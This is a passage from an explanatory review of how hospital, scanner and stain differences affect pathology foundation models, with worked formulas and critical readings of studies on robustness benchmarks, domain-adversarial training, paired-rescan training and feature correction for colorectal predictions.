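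The same model can also look robust on one set and fragile on another. UNI's index was 0.88 on the oesophagus set but 0.11 on the lymph node set. The lymph node slides came from two Dutch hospitals with different scanners, so that index includes the full effect of a scanner change.

A model with a very low index can still classify patches accurately if they come from hospitals already in the data. On the lymph nodes, UNI's features separated tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 98%, because most patches had close neighbours with the same tissue from the same hospital. Patches from a new hospital would have no such neighbours until that hospital had contributed labelled patches.

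Scores that developers report for their own models also call for some caution. Aignostics helped create PathoROB and uses it to show that its own Atlas 2 is robust. Developers can also train models to score well on the benchmark. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) used extra training to raise the average score of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87.

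### From counting neighbours to measuring distances

The index leaves out most of the lymph node patches. Grisi and colleagues looked at each patch's 11 nearest neighbours, the number that the PathoROB procedure selects for that set. Between 86% and 93% of these neighbours shared both the patch's tissue and its hospital, so they didn't count. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of patches had any neighbour that counted. Two models' scores can therefore be based on largely different patches.

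In July 2026, Grisi and colleagues proposed a margin that gives every patch a score. For each patch, they find the five nearest patches with the same biology from another site, and the five nearest with other biology from the same site, however far away these are. If *d*_SO and *d*_OS are the average distances to the two groups, the margin is

(*d*_OS − *d*_SO) / (*d*_OS + *d*_SO)

Suppose a patch lies at an average distance of 0.20 from matching tissue from other hospitals and 0.30 from different tissue from the same hospital. The margin is the difference divided by the sum, 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. Swapping the distances gives −0.20, which means that the hospital has more influence than the tissue type for that patch. Doubling both distances leaves the margin unchanged, so spreading all the patches further apart does not improve a model's result.

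On the lymph nodes, the median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models and ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. The margin was zero or negative for 13% of patches with Virchow2, compared with 23% with CONCH. Across all 20 models, this share ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

The margin adds little if the aim is only to rank models, because its rankings had correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 with those of the index. Grisi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on data in which site and label were increasingly linked, and measured how much accuracy each model retained. Across the three sets, the correlation between robustness and retained accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93 for the margin and 0.86 to 0.92 for the index. At hospitals absent from the training data, the correlations were lower, at 0.64 to 0.85 for the margin and 0.65 to 0.84 for the index.

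A researcher can use each patch's margin to see where a model is fragile. For instance, if the patches with negative margins were mostly signet-ring cancers, an average over all patches could hide that weakness. Grisi and colleagues suggest this use but haven't yet demonstrated it.

They also measured four models that produce one set of features for a whole slide, using prostate biopsies from two hospitals. One of the four had a positive median margin when the classes were benign and cancer, but all four medians were negative when the classes were benign tissue and five cancer grades. The two tests used different samples, so the finer classes may not be the only cause of the difference. But the pattern makes sense, because tissue differs less between finer classes. The same features might then work well for identifying colorectal tissue types and less well for detecting MSI. Nobody seems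 to have measured this margin on either colorectal task.

A weak signature doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier either. Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven models on nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from one hospital. The features from HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, identified the slide most often (90% of the time, against 11% for guessing). HistoEncoder also had the highest accuracy on slides left out of training, at 60%. Virchow2's features identified the slide less often, 81% of the time, but its accuracy on left-out slides was only 47%. Nine slides are too few to rank the models, but HistoEncoder's results show that a model's features can contain both strong slide-specific information and strong biological information.

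### Does the site affect whole-slide predictions?

Most medical uses need a prediction for a slide or a patient, so the site matters only if its influence survives when a classifier combines the patches. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this with six foundation models and four tasks, none of them colorectal:

- benign or malignant skin tumours;
- lymph nodes with or without breast cancer;
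- two types of breast cancer;
- two types of lung cancer.

Each task used slides from two centres. The researchers left the foundation models unchanged and trained two kinds of slide-level classifier on the models' features, one based on attention and the other on a transformer.

They varied how strongly the centre predicted the label in the training set, while keeping the number of slides fixed. Their measure of the link is Cramér's *V*, which for two classes and two centres is

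*V* = √(χ²/*M*), with χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)²/*E*

*M* is the number of slides, *O* the observed number in each combination of class and centre, and *E* the number expected if class and centre were unrelated. Suppose two centres each supply 100 slides, with 75 positive at one and 25 at the other. The expected number is 50 in all four combinations, so χ² = 4 × 25²/50 = 50 and *V* = √(50/200) = 0.5. *V* ranges from 0, when the centre gives no information about the label, to 1, when the label can be predicted perfectly from the centre.

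Carretero and colleagues trained classifiers at five values of *V* from 0 to 1, with ten random training sets per value in each of five folds. Class and centre were always unrelated in the test data. A classifier that relied only on the centre would therefore have a balanced accuracy of about 50%, while one that relied only on tissue should stay equally accurate as *V* rises.

Their summary score is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against *V*, which is roughly the average balanced accuracy over all strengths of the link. For example, balanced accuracies of 90%, 88%, 84%, 75% and 50% at the five values of *V* would give a score of 79.3. The table lists the published scores for uncorrected features.

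| Model | Skin | Lymph nodes | Breast cancer type | Lung cancer type | Average, attention | Average, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| UNI2-h | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| H-optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
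| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 65.3 |

The four task columns are for the attention classifier. Balanced accuracy fell across models and datasets as the link grew stronger. Carretero and colleagues conclude that site information in the features affects slide-level predictions. The design supports this conclusion well because the test images stayed the same and only the make-up of the training set changed.

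The score is less suitable for comparing models, because it combines accuracy and robustness. A score of 68 could come from a classifier that stays at 68% or from one that falls steadily from 86% to 50%. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. KEEP was among the best models on breast and lung cancer types but the worst on lymph nodes with the attention classifier.

CONCH and KEEP, the two models with the highest averages, were trained on images paired with text. Carretero and colleagues suggest that this kind of training makes features less dependent on the site, and BIFOLD reports a similar advantage in PathoROB. But training with text isn't enough on its own, since MUSK, also trained with text, had an index of only 0.37 on lymph nodes in the comparison by Grisi and colleagues, below that of the photograph network.

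The way a classifier combines patches also mattered, but less than the choice of model. The attention classifier did better on average with five of the six models, and its average advantage across all six was 1.2 points.

Carretero and colleagues then tried to remove differences between centres from the features with ComBat, which adjusts the average and spread of each feature at each centre. The score fell in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset and rose in 14, with an average loss of 0.6 points. It rose by 7.8 points for CONCH on lymph nodes with the transformer classifier and fell by 8.5 points for KEEP on breast cancer types with the attention classifier. One likely reason for the losses is that when most positive slides come from one centre, removing differences between centres also removes some of the difference between classes.

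Two limits also make it hard to predict performance losses at a real hospital from this experiment. First, the test slides came from the same centres as the training slides, so the experiment measured reliance on a shortcut but not the effect of an unfamiliar scanner. Second, the training sets were small. In the breast cancer task, the two centres had only 39 slides of the rarer type between them, and at *V* = 1 all the training slides of that type had to come from one centre.

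Strong links between hospital and MSI status are also unusual. If two equally large hospitals have MSI in 15% and 10% of tumours, *V* is 0.08. Bustos and colleagues combined Spanish collections with MSI rates of 34% and 7.4%, which would give a *V* of 0.33 if both groups were the same size. Recognising the site therefore helps a classifier much less when it is trained on consecutive patients from ordinary hospitals than when it is trained on collections assembled for different purposes.

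### Colorectal predictions

Colorectal slides show the same signatures. For each of eight foundation models, Henriksen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's features to recognise which of five scanners had produced an image. They trained the classifiers on one group of colorectal patients and tested them on another. Accuracy ranged from 98.6% with Hibou-L to 100% with Phikon-v2, where guessing gives 20%. Differences between patients can't explain this, because nearly all the slides had gone through every scanner.

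They also trained classifiers to predict whether patients would have a good or poor outcome, and compared the predictions for different images of the same patient's tumour. These images included rescans of one slide and a second slide prepared in another country. The predictions for two images matched about 80% of the time with Hibou-L, 86% with Phikon-v2 and 90% to 93% with the other six models. Some matches would occur by chance, since a classifier that randomly predicted a good outcome for 70% of images would still give two images the same prediction 58% of the time. Some patients received extreme scores for opposite outcomes, so the changes weren't limited to borderline cases.

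The classifiers that predict spread to the lymph nodes were tested on slides scanned on two machines that had also supplied training images. With Virchow2, the predictions for the two scans of a slide still differed 17% of the time. The average AUROC was only 0.64, so the signs these classifiers found in the tissue were weak.

MSI is easier to see, and the staining test by Schoenpflug and colleagues suggests that MSI predictions are also more stable. Results are fairly encouraging for soft tissue tumours too. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai and colleagues found that foundation models performed well despite changes of stain and scanner, particularly after training on a small number of slides with varied stains.

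A small MSI test shows that classifiers using the same features can perform differently on new data. Raju (2026), in *Biological Spatial Priors Regularize Foundation Model Representations for Cross-Site MSI Generalization*, trained classifiers on 137 colon cancer slides from TCGA and tested them on 50 rectal cancer slides, 49 of them stable. An attention classifier using Virchow2 features reached an AUROC of 0.93 in cross-validation on colon cancer, but correctly classified only 20 of the 49 stable rectal tumours. A variant of the attention method correctly classified 46 using the same features.

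Raju attributes the poor result to textures or colours specific to the colon slides. A shift in the scores relative to the threshold could also explain it. The rectal set has only one MSI tumour, so the test can't show whether the model also ranked the tumours poorly. Both sets of slides come from TCGA and may share hospitals, so the change of organ may have mattered more than the change of hospital.

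## Can training make a classifier ignore the site?

Training can make a classifier depend less on the site, but no method removes the dependence entirely. The best colorectal evidence comes from Henriksen and colleagues, who trained classifiers on paired rescans of the same slides. This cut the variation in predictions between images of the same tumour by roughly half or more, generally without lowering accuracy. Methods that use labelled images from several hospitals have a weaker record.

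The methods need different data:

| Method | Data needed for training | Data needed from the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training on several sites | labelled images from each site | none |
| Adaptation to a new site | labelled images from the old site | unlabelled images |
| Training on paired rescans | slides scanned on at least two scanners | none |
| One-slide correction | slides scanned on at least two scanners | only the slide to be classified |

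### Training against a site detector

The simplest way to use several labelled sites is to pool their data. Therrien and Doyle's network scored 3 points higher when trained on pooled data than when trained on the better single source. But a network trained on pooled data can still use the site signature as a shortcut, so domain-adversarial training penalises features that reveal the site.

It uses three networks. A feature extractor turns the image into features, a classifier predicts the label from them, and a site detector tries to predict the hospital from the same features. If *p* is the probability that a network gives to the correct answer, its loss is −log *p*, averaged over the images. The site detector learns to minimise its own loss, *L*_site. The other two networks learn to minimise

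*L*_class − λ*L*_site

The minus sign means the feature extractor does better when the site detector does worse. After many rounds, the features should contain little that identifies the hospital.

λ sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose there are two hospitals, and the detector gives the correct one a probability of 90%. If the feature extractor changes the features so that the detector can only guess, that probability falls to 50% and *L*_site rises from 0.11 to 0.69. With λ = 1, this rise would offset a fall from 90% to 50% in the probability of the correct tissue label. A large λ can therefore destroy useful information, while a small one may leave the signature in place.

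Hiding the site doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The MSI classifier of Bustos and colleagues kept its overall AUROC after such a penalty.

### When hiding the site hides the disease

Differences in disease rates can help a detector identify the hospital. Suppose 34% of tumours at hospital A and 7.4% at hospital B have MSI, the rates in the two groups that Bustos and colleagues combined. Suppose also that both hospitals supply the same number of tumours, and that one feature shows perfectly whether a tumour has MSI. A detector that predicts hospital A when the feature is present and hospital B when it is absent would be right for 34% of tumours from A and 92.6% from B, or 63% overall. The penalty would therefore push the feature extractor to weaken a perfect sign of MSI, even if both hospitals stained and scanned their slides identically.

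The cost has a lower limit. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier must flag the same share *q* of tumours at each. Its error rate at a hospital is at least the difference between the share it flags and the share that has MSI:

error at A ≥ |*q* − 0.34|, error at B ≥ |*q* − 0.074|

Whatever the value of *q*, the two errors add up to at least 26.6%, an average of 13.3% per hospital. A program that called every tumour stable would have an average error of 20.7%, so hiding the site perfectly would leave little room for useful predictions. For hospitals with more similar MSI rates, such as 15% and 10%, the minimum average error is only 2.5%.

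One remedy is to weight the training patients so that MSI is equally common at every site. Another is to use separate site detectors for MSI tumours and stable ones. A feature that perfectly indicates MSI can't help identify the hospital when all the tumours have MSI. Both remedies need MSI labels from every site.

### Thirty methods compared

Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, compared 30 training methods on three tasks:

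- finding breast cancer in lymph nodes, with slides from five Dutch hospitals;
- telling dividing cells from lookalikes in five tumour types from humans and dogs;
- telling tumour from other tissue in colorectal, uterine, ovarian and stomach cancer.

The researchers left out one hospital or tumour type at a time, trained each method on the rest and tested it on the one left out, which gave 14 test groups. They ran each method nine times per group, with three random choices of settings and three repeats of each. They then repeated everything with small samples of the data, for a total of 7,560 runs. All methods used the same network design, ResNet-50.

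The table shows F1 scores on the full data. F1 combines the share of positives that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. Plain training means training on pooled data from the sites with ordinary augmentation.

| Method | Lymph nodes | Dividing cells | Four cancers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on pathology images | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 |
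| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Macenko normalisation | 92.9 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 |
| Plain training | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Conditional domain-adversarial training | 90.9 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 91.5 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 80.9 |

Pathology pretraining beat plain training by 5.1 points on average, and stain augmentation beat it by 3.9. Plain training ranked 17th of the 30 methods, but most of those above it were only one or two points better. Domain-adversarial training did worse than plain training on all three tasks.

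Stain augmentation added 9.7 points on the four-cancer task, but only 0.7 and 1.3 on the other two. Even the large gain may have little to do with stain. With only 3% of the four-cancer patches, plain training scored 87.3, ten points higher than with all of them, and stain augmentation scored 87.4. Plain training may have overfitted the full set, and augmentation may have prevented that. The validation patches came from the same cancers as the training patches, so they might not have revealed the overfitting.

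The pretrained network's result on the four-cancer images may be inflated, because it had already processed unlabelled slides from TCGA, the source of all those images. On the lymph nodes, where it had no such advantage, it did no better than plain training on the full data. But with 1% of the patches it scored 93.2, against 85.8 for plain training, so pretraining seems to help most when labels are scarce.

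Domain-adversarial training lost 4 points on the lymph nodes. Differences in disease frequency can't explain the loss, because every hospital supplied as many tumour patches as normal ones. The method's results varied considerably between hospitals, which suggests that it was hard to keep training stable when the networks were trained against each other.

The benchmark provides little evidence about how well classifiers work on colorectal cancer at a new hospital. Its colorectal test ran networks trained on the other three cancers on 40 TCGA slides, so it measured the effect of a new organ. Accuracy on those slides averaged about 81% across the methods. The experiments also predate most current foundation models, which Zamanitajeddin and colleagues expected to improve on the pretrained ResNet-50.

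### Adapting with unlabelled images

A new hospital often has thousands of slides but no tissue labels. A site detector doesn't need tissue labels, so developers can train it to distinguish the old hospital's patches from the new one's, while the classifier learns from the old hospital's labels.

*Domain-Adaptive Learning* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2023) tested this on the six classes shared by CRC-TP, from England, and NCT-CRC-HE-100K (NCT), from Germany. The table gives accuracy on the second dataset named in each column.

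| Method | Network | CRC-TP to NCT | NCT to CRC-TP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | ResNet-50 | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Conditional domain-adversarial | ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 61.4% |
| Domain-adversarial | ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 66.6% |
| CHATTY, a later adversarial method | ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 67.9% |
| TVT | vision transformer | 86.5% | 73.2% |
| Method by Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 87.7% | 74.8% |

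Domain-adversarial training gained about 33 points in each direction with the same network. In the conditional version, the site detector receives the predicted class as well as the features, which should help match tumour with tumour and muscle with muscle. This version did worse than the simpler one, possibly because many predictions on the new images are wrong at first, so the method matches the wrong tissues.

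Gupta and colleagues added four more terms to the conditional loss. Two of them reduce the distance between the average features of the two datasets, and the other two discourage ambiguous predictions on the unlabelled images. Their method beat CHATTY by 6.6 points on average, but it also used a much deeper network, so some of the gain may come from the network rather than the new loss terms.

The large gains partly reflect a weak starting point. The newer networks that Subramanian and colleagues trained on NCT-CRC-HE-100K all exceeded 60% at Stanford without adaptation. The classes and slides differed, but the comparison suggests that a modern network would gain less from adaptation.

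The test also favoured adaptation, because Gupta and colleagues trained the network on all the unlabelled target images and measured its accuracy on images from that same dataset. The results show how well a network can adapt to a fixed collection, which could be useful for labelling an archive, but not how well it would classify images from the hospital's next patients.

Both datasets also have roughly equal numbers of patches in each class. One of the added loss terms rewards predictions that spread evenly over the classes, which suits these datasets but not most hospitals. If 40% of a hospital's patches were stroma, the term would push the network to assign some of them to other classes. The strength of such terms is also hard to set, because a hospital without labels can't check which setting works best. Gupta and colleagues used the same strengths in both directions but don't explain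 how they chose them.

### Learning from paired rescans

Paired rescans avoid the problem of differing disease frequency. Both scans show the same patients, so any difference between the two images is technical. MSI is also equally common in both sets, so even a feature that identified MSI perfectly would not help identify the scanner.

Henriksen and colleagues used this to train classifiers on features from eight foundation models, which they left unchanged. Software aligned the two scans of each slide so that every patch on one scanner had a partner showing the same tissue on the other. The classifier passed the patch features through three small layers and combined them by attention. Its loss had three parts:

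*L* = *L*_class + λ*L*_embedding + λ*L*_score

*L*_class is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. *L*_embedding compares patch features after the three layers. For patch *i* on scanner *a*, with features *z*ᵢᵃ, and its partner on scanner *b*, it is

−log [ exp(sim(*z*ᵢᵃ, *z*ᵢᵇ)/τ) / (exp(sim(*z*ᵢᵃ, *z*ᵢᵇ)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(*z*ᵢᵃ, *z*ⱼᵃ)/τ)) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction, and τ is 0.1. The sum runs over five patches from a different patient, scanned on the same scanner as patch *i*. The loss is averaged over all patches and both directions, *a* to *b* and *b* to *a*.

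The choice of those five patches matters. Suppose the features mostly reflect tissue, so that a patch has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.5 to each of the five others. The loss is then 0.09. If the features mostly reflect the scanner, the similarities might be 0.6 to the partner and 0.8 to each of the others, which gives a loss of 3.6. Training can reduce that loss only by making the features depend less on the scanner.

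*L*_score is the mean squared difference between the class scores for the two scans. Henriksen and colleagues added it because the last layers could magnify a small remaining difference in the features. They always gave the two extra terms the same weight, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

The first task was to predict survival after surgery. The training data came from 1,138 patients who had either remained free of recurrence for over five years or died of the cancer within three. Each slide was scanned on both an Aperio AT2 and a NanoZoomer XR. Data from another 1,112 patients, whose slides were scanned on five machines, were used to choose the weight λ and the checkpoint. The test used nearly 2,900 patients from a British trial, most of whom had both a Norwegian and a British slide.

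The other task was to predict spread to the lymph nodes in T1 cancers, which have grown no further than the layer beneath the bowel lining. This matters because doctors can sometimes remove such a tumour without removing the lymph nodes. Only 86 of the 1,234 training patients had T1 tumours, so the team also trained on more advanced ones. The test used 290 patients from 21 Dutch hospitals.

For each foundation model and task, the researchers trained 20 classifiers at each of 28 values of λ. The table compares ordinary training (λ = 0) with training at the chosen λ. Inconsistency is the average standard deviation of a patient's score across images, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in a reference set. Agreement is the share of patients who get the same prediction from two images, averaged over pairs of scanners.

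| Foundation model | Survival, inconsistency | Survival, agreement | Lymph nodes, inconsistency | Lymph nodes, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-0 | 0.42 → 0.16 | 90.3% → 93.8% | 0.17 → 0.09 | 84.9% → 94.9% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.31 → 0.14 | 91.0% → 94.5% | 0.16 → 0.07 | 84.8% → 96.1% |
| Hibou-L | 0.65 → 0.20 | 74.9% → 92.0% | 0.21 → 0.11 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.54 → 0.23 | 82.0% → 90.7% | 0.24 → 0.10 | 80.0% → 92.6% |
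| Prov-GigaPath | 0.47 → 0.16 | 85.1% → 95.3% | 0.17 → 0.09 | 85.7% → 92.7% |
| UNI | 0.41 → 0.15 | 85.7% → 93.9% | 0.28 → 0.12 | 75.2% → 91.9% |
| UNI2-h | 0.43 → 0.16 | 90.0% → 93.4% | 0.17 → 0.08 | 84.2% → 96.0% |
| Virchow2 | 0.34 → 0.13 | 91.0% → 95.2% | 0.22 → 0.08 | 80.0% → 97.1% |

For survival, inconsistency fell by 54% to 69%. The values in the paper's main text instead imply a fall of 64% to 72%, perhaps because the two sets of figures cover different images. Either way, the training method mattered more than the choice of foundation model. The most consistent model with ordinary training, H-optimus-1, was less consistent than every model trained on rescans.

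Rescans also seem to provide a benefit that colour augmentation doesn't. In the survival task, every training scan had a random change of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, with or without the extra loss terms. But each scan kept the same change throughout training, which is weaker than the usual practice of drawing a new one each time the scan is used.

### Did accuracy suffer?

Consistency alone doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that gave every patient the same score would be perfectly consistent. As λ rose from 0, consistency and accuracy both improved at first, but beyond some point accuracy fell while consistency kept improving. The best λ differed widely between foundation models, from 20 to 150 for survival and from 7.5 to 150 for lymph nodes, so a developer would probably need a separate set of patients to choose it.

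At the chosen values, the survival scores ranked patients by time to death about as well as before or slightly better. Predictions of lymph node spread improved more. With ordinary training, only the classifiers built on Hibou-L had an average AUROC above 0.7; with the extra terms, all eight did. Virchow2 improved most, from 0.64 to 0.73. Henriksen and colleagues suggest that the extra terms steer the classifier towards biological features, which would explain why accuracy can rise along with consistency.

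The lymph node gains may be overstated. Henriksen and colleagues say they had no tuning set for this task, yet they report a best λ for each model. If they chose it on the Dutch test patients, picking the best of 28 values would inflate the results. Their significance tests compare training runs, so they don't account for the small number of patients. With 121 patients who had lymph node spread and 169 who didn't, an AUROC of 0.7 has a 95% interval of about ±0.06. The difference between two classifiers tested on the same patients usually has a narrower interval, but a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 for one model would still be unconvincing.

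The survival test is stronger evidence about new scanners than the lymph node test, whose slides came from new hospitals but were scanned on the two main scanners used in training. In the survival test, three of the five Norwegian scanners were not used in training, though their images were used to choose λ. The British slides came from another laboratory and from scanner models used for neither step, and their scores also moved closer to those of the Norwegian slides. The method may therefore help with differences in staining and section thickness, even though the training pairs differed only in the scanner.

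The main drawback is that the training slides must be scanned twice. A hospital that uses the finished classifier needs only one scan per slide. Henriksen and colleagues think software could generate the second version of each slide, but they expect this to help less than real rescans. For 61 Japanese patients in the lymph node training set whose slides were scanned only once, they used a recoloured copy as the second version.

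### Fine-tuning the foundation model

Training on rescans for each task doesn't change the foundation model, so the next developer has to repeat the work. Changing the foundation model could make its features more robust for many tasks at once.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents a method called SPECTRA that does this with small adapters. An adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

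*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. At rank 32, which SPECTRA uses, *B* is 1,000 by 32 and *A* is 32 by 1,000, so training sets only 64,000 weights. The adapters made up less than 5% of each model's weights.

The training images came from PLISM, the set with many stains and scanners. In each step, the program picks two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 places in the tissue. For a patch from one combination, the model has to find the same place among 900 patches from the other. All 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, so recognising either doesn't help the model find the match. The method needs no diagnostic labels, and the selected versions of the models had trained for only 100 to 200 steps.

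SPECTRA's training data excluded two scanners and three stains. In tests on image pairs that included at least one of these scanners or stains, the seven adapted models picked the matching patch from 256 candidates 99% of the time when only the scanner differed and 88% to 93% of the time when only the stain differed. Before adaptation, the lowest rates were 75% and 56%, respectively. The tests used the same tissue as training, so they cover new scanners and stains but not new patients.

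The average robustness index also rose for all seven models, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to a range of 0.84–0.91. Because the developers used that index to decide when to stop training, its rise is weaker evidence than the results on other benchmarks.

Those include several colorectal tests, with mostly favourable results:

| Colorectal test | Result after adaptation |
|---|---|
| Naming tissue in patches | F1 up for six of seven models, by 0.7 to 2.4 points |
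| MSI in colon cancer, Midnight-12k | AUROC up from 0.79 to 0.86 |
| MSI in colon cancer, OpenMidnight 1.1 | AUROC up from 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Mutation in the gene APC, Midnight-12k | AUROC down from 0.74 to 0.69 |
| Gene activity in colon cancer | better for five of seven models |
| Gene activity in rectal cancer | better for two of seven models |

But adaptation worsened average calibration for four of the seven models. Scores for distinguishing 32 cancer types in TCGA fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. Many TCGA hospitals supplied only one type of cancer, so the scores may have fallen because the adapted models were less able to guess the cancer type from the hospital. The models may also have lost real biological information, and the developers say they can't tell from their experiments which explanation is right.

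Filiot and colleagues' fine-tuning raised the average robustness index of ten models to 0.87 without using any images from the five Dutch hospitals in the lymph node part of that benchmark. With the original Phikon-v2, an automatic grouping of patches from those hospitals matched the hospitals moderately well (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but matched tumour status no better than chance (0.00). After fine-tuning, agreement fell to 0.01 for the hospital and rose to 0.67 for tumour status.

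The AUROC for MSI in colon cancer also rose with all ten models, by an average of 0.036 (range 0.005 to 0.069). For KRAS mutations, which are harder to see, it rose with six models, fell with three and stayed the same with one.

Both projects trained and tested their MSI classifiers on patients from the same collection, CPTAC, a US programme that studies the genes and proteins of tumours. The gains therefore show that fine-tuning preserves or improves information about MSI. The fine-tuning is meant to reduce the drop in performance when an MSI classifier moves to a new hospital, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

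Other groups can check SPECTRA more thoroughly than the work by Filiot and colleagues. SPECTRA's developers published their code and used public images. Filiot and colleagues released two of their ten fine-tuned models but haven't disclosed the training data or the method, so others can test those two models but can't apply the method to a new one.

### Correcting features from a single slide

Changing the model may be unnecessary if a scanner shifts all features in much the same way. Filiot and colleagues plotted the features of 225 colorectal patches from several scanners and found clouds of similar shape in different positions, as if each scanner had added a constant. Hou and Huang developed a correction that estimates such a shift from the slide itself:

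1. Paired rescans show which directions in feature space change most with the scanner.
2. For a region on a new slide, the program takes the slide's other regions and compares each with similar tissue from a reference scanner.
3. The median difference along the scanner-related directions gives an estimate of the slide's shift.
4. A formula learned from the paired rescans converts this into a predicted shift for the region, and the program subtracts it.

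The hospital doesn't need to rescan anything or record which scanner it used. Hou and Huang tested the method with features from two models on 48 slides scanned on five machines. For scanners that had supplied training pairs, the correction reduced the distance between a region's features and those from the reference scanner by 38.5% with one model and 21.1% with the other. For scanners left out of training, the reductions were 25.6% and 16.3%.

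Most of the difference between scanners therefore remained. Filiot and colleagues argue that correcting a model's final features can't fully remove a scanner's effect, because in their fine-tuned model the improvement began many layers earlier. This evidence is indirect because they didn't test such a correction, but Hou and Huang's results are consistent with their argument.

A simpler formula that ignores the rest of the slide brought one model's features even closer to the reference, by 48% for familiar scanners and 29% for new ones. But on new scanners it moved about 20% of regions clearly further away, compared with 3% for the one-slide method. Hou and Huang also built an optional safety check, but they report results without it because it would have rejected every correction with this few slides.

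They didn't test any diagnostic task on real slides, and didn't identify the tissue as colorectal. The directions that the method corrects may also contain biological information, so bringing features closer to those from a reference scanner may not improve predictions.
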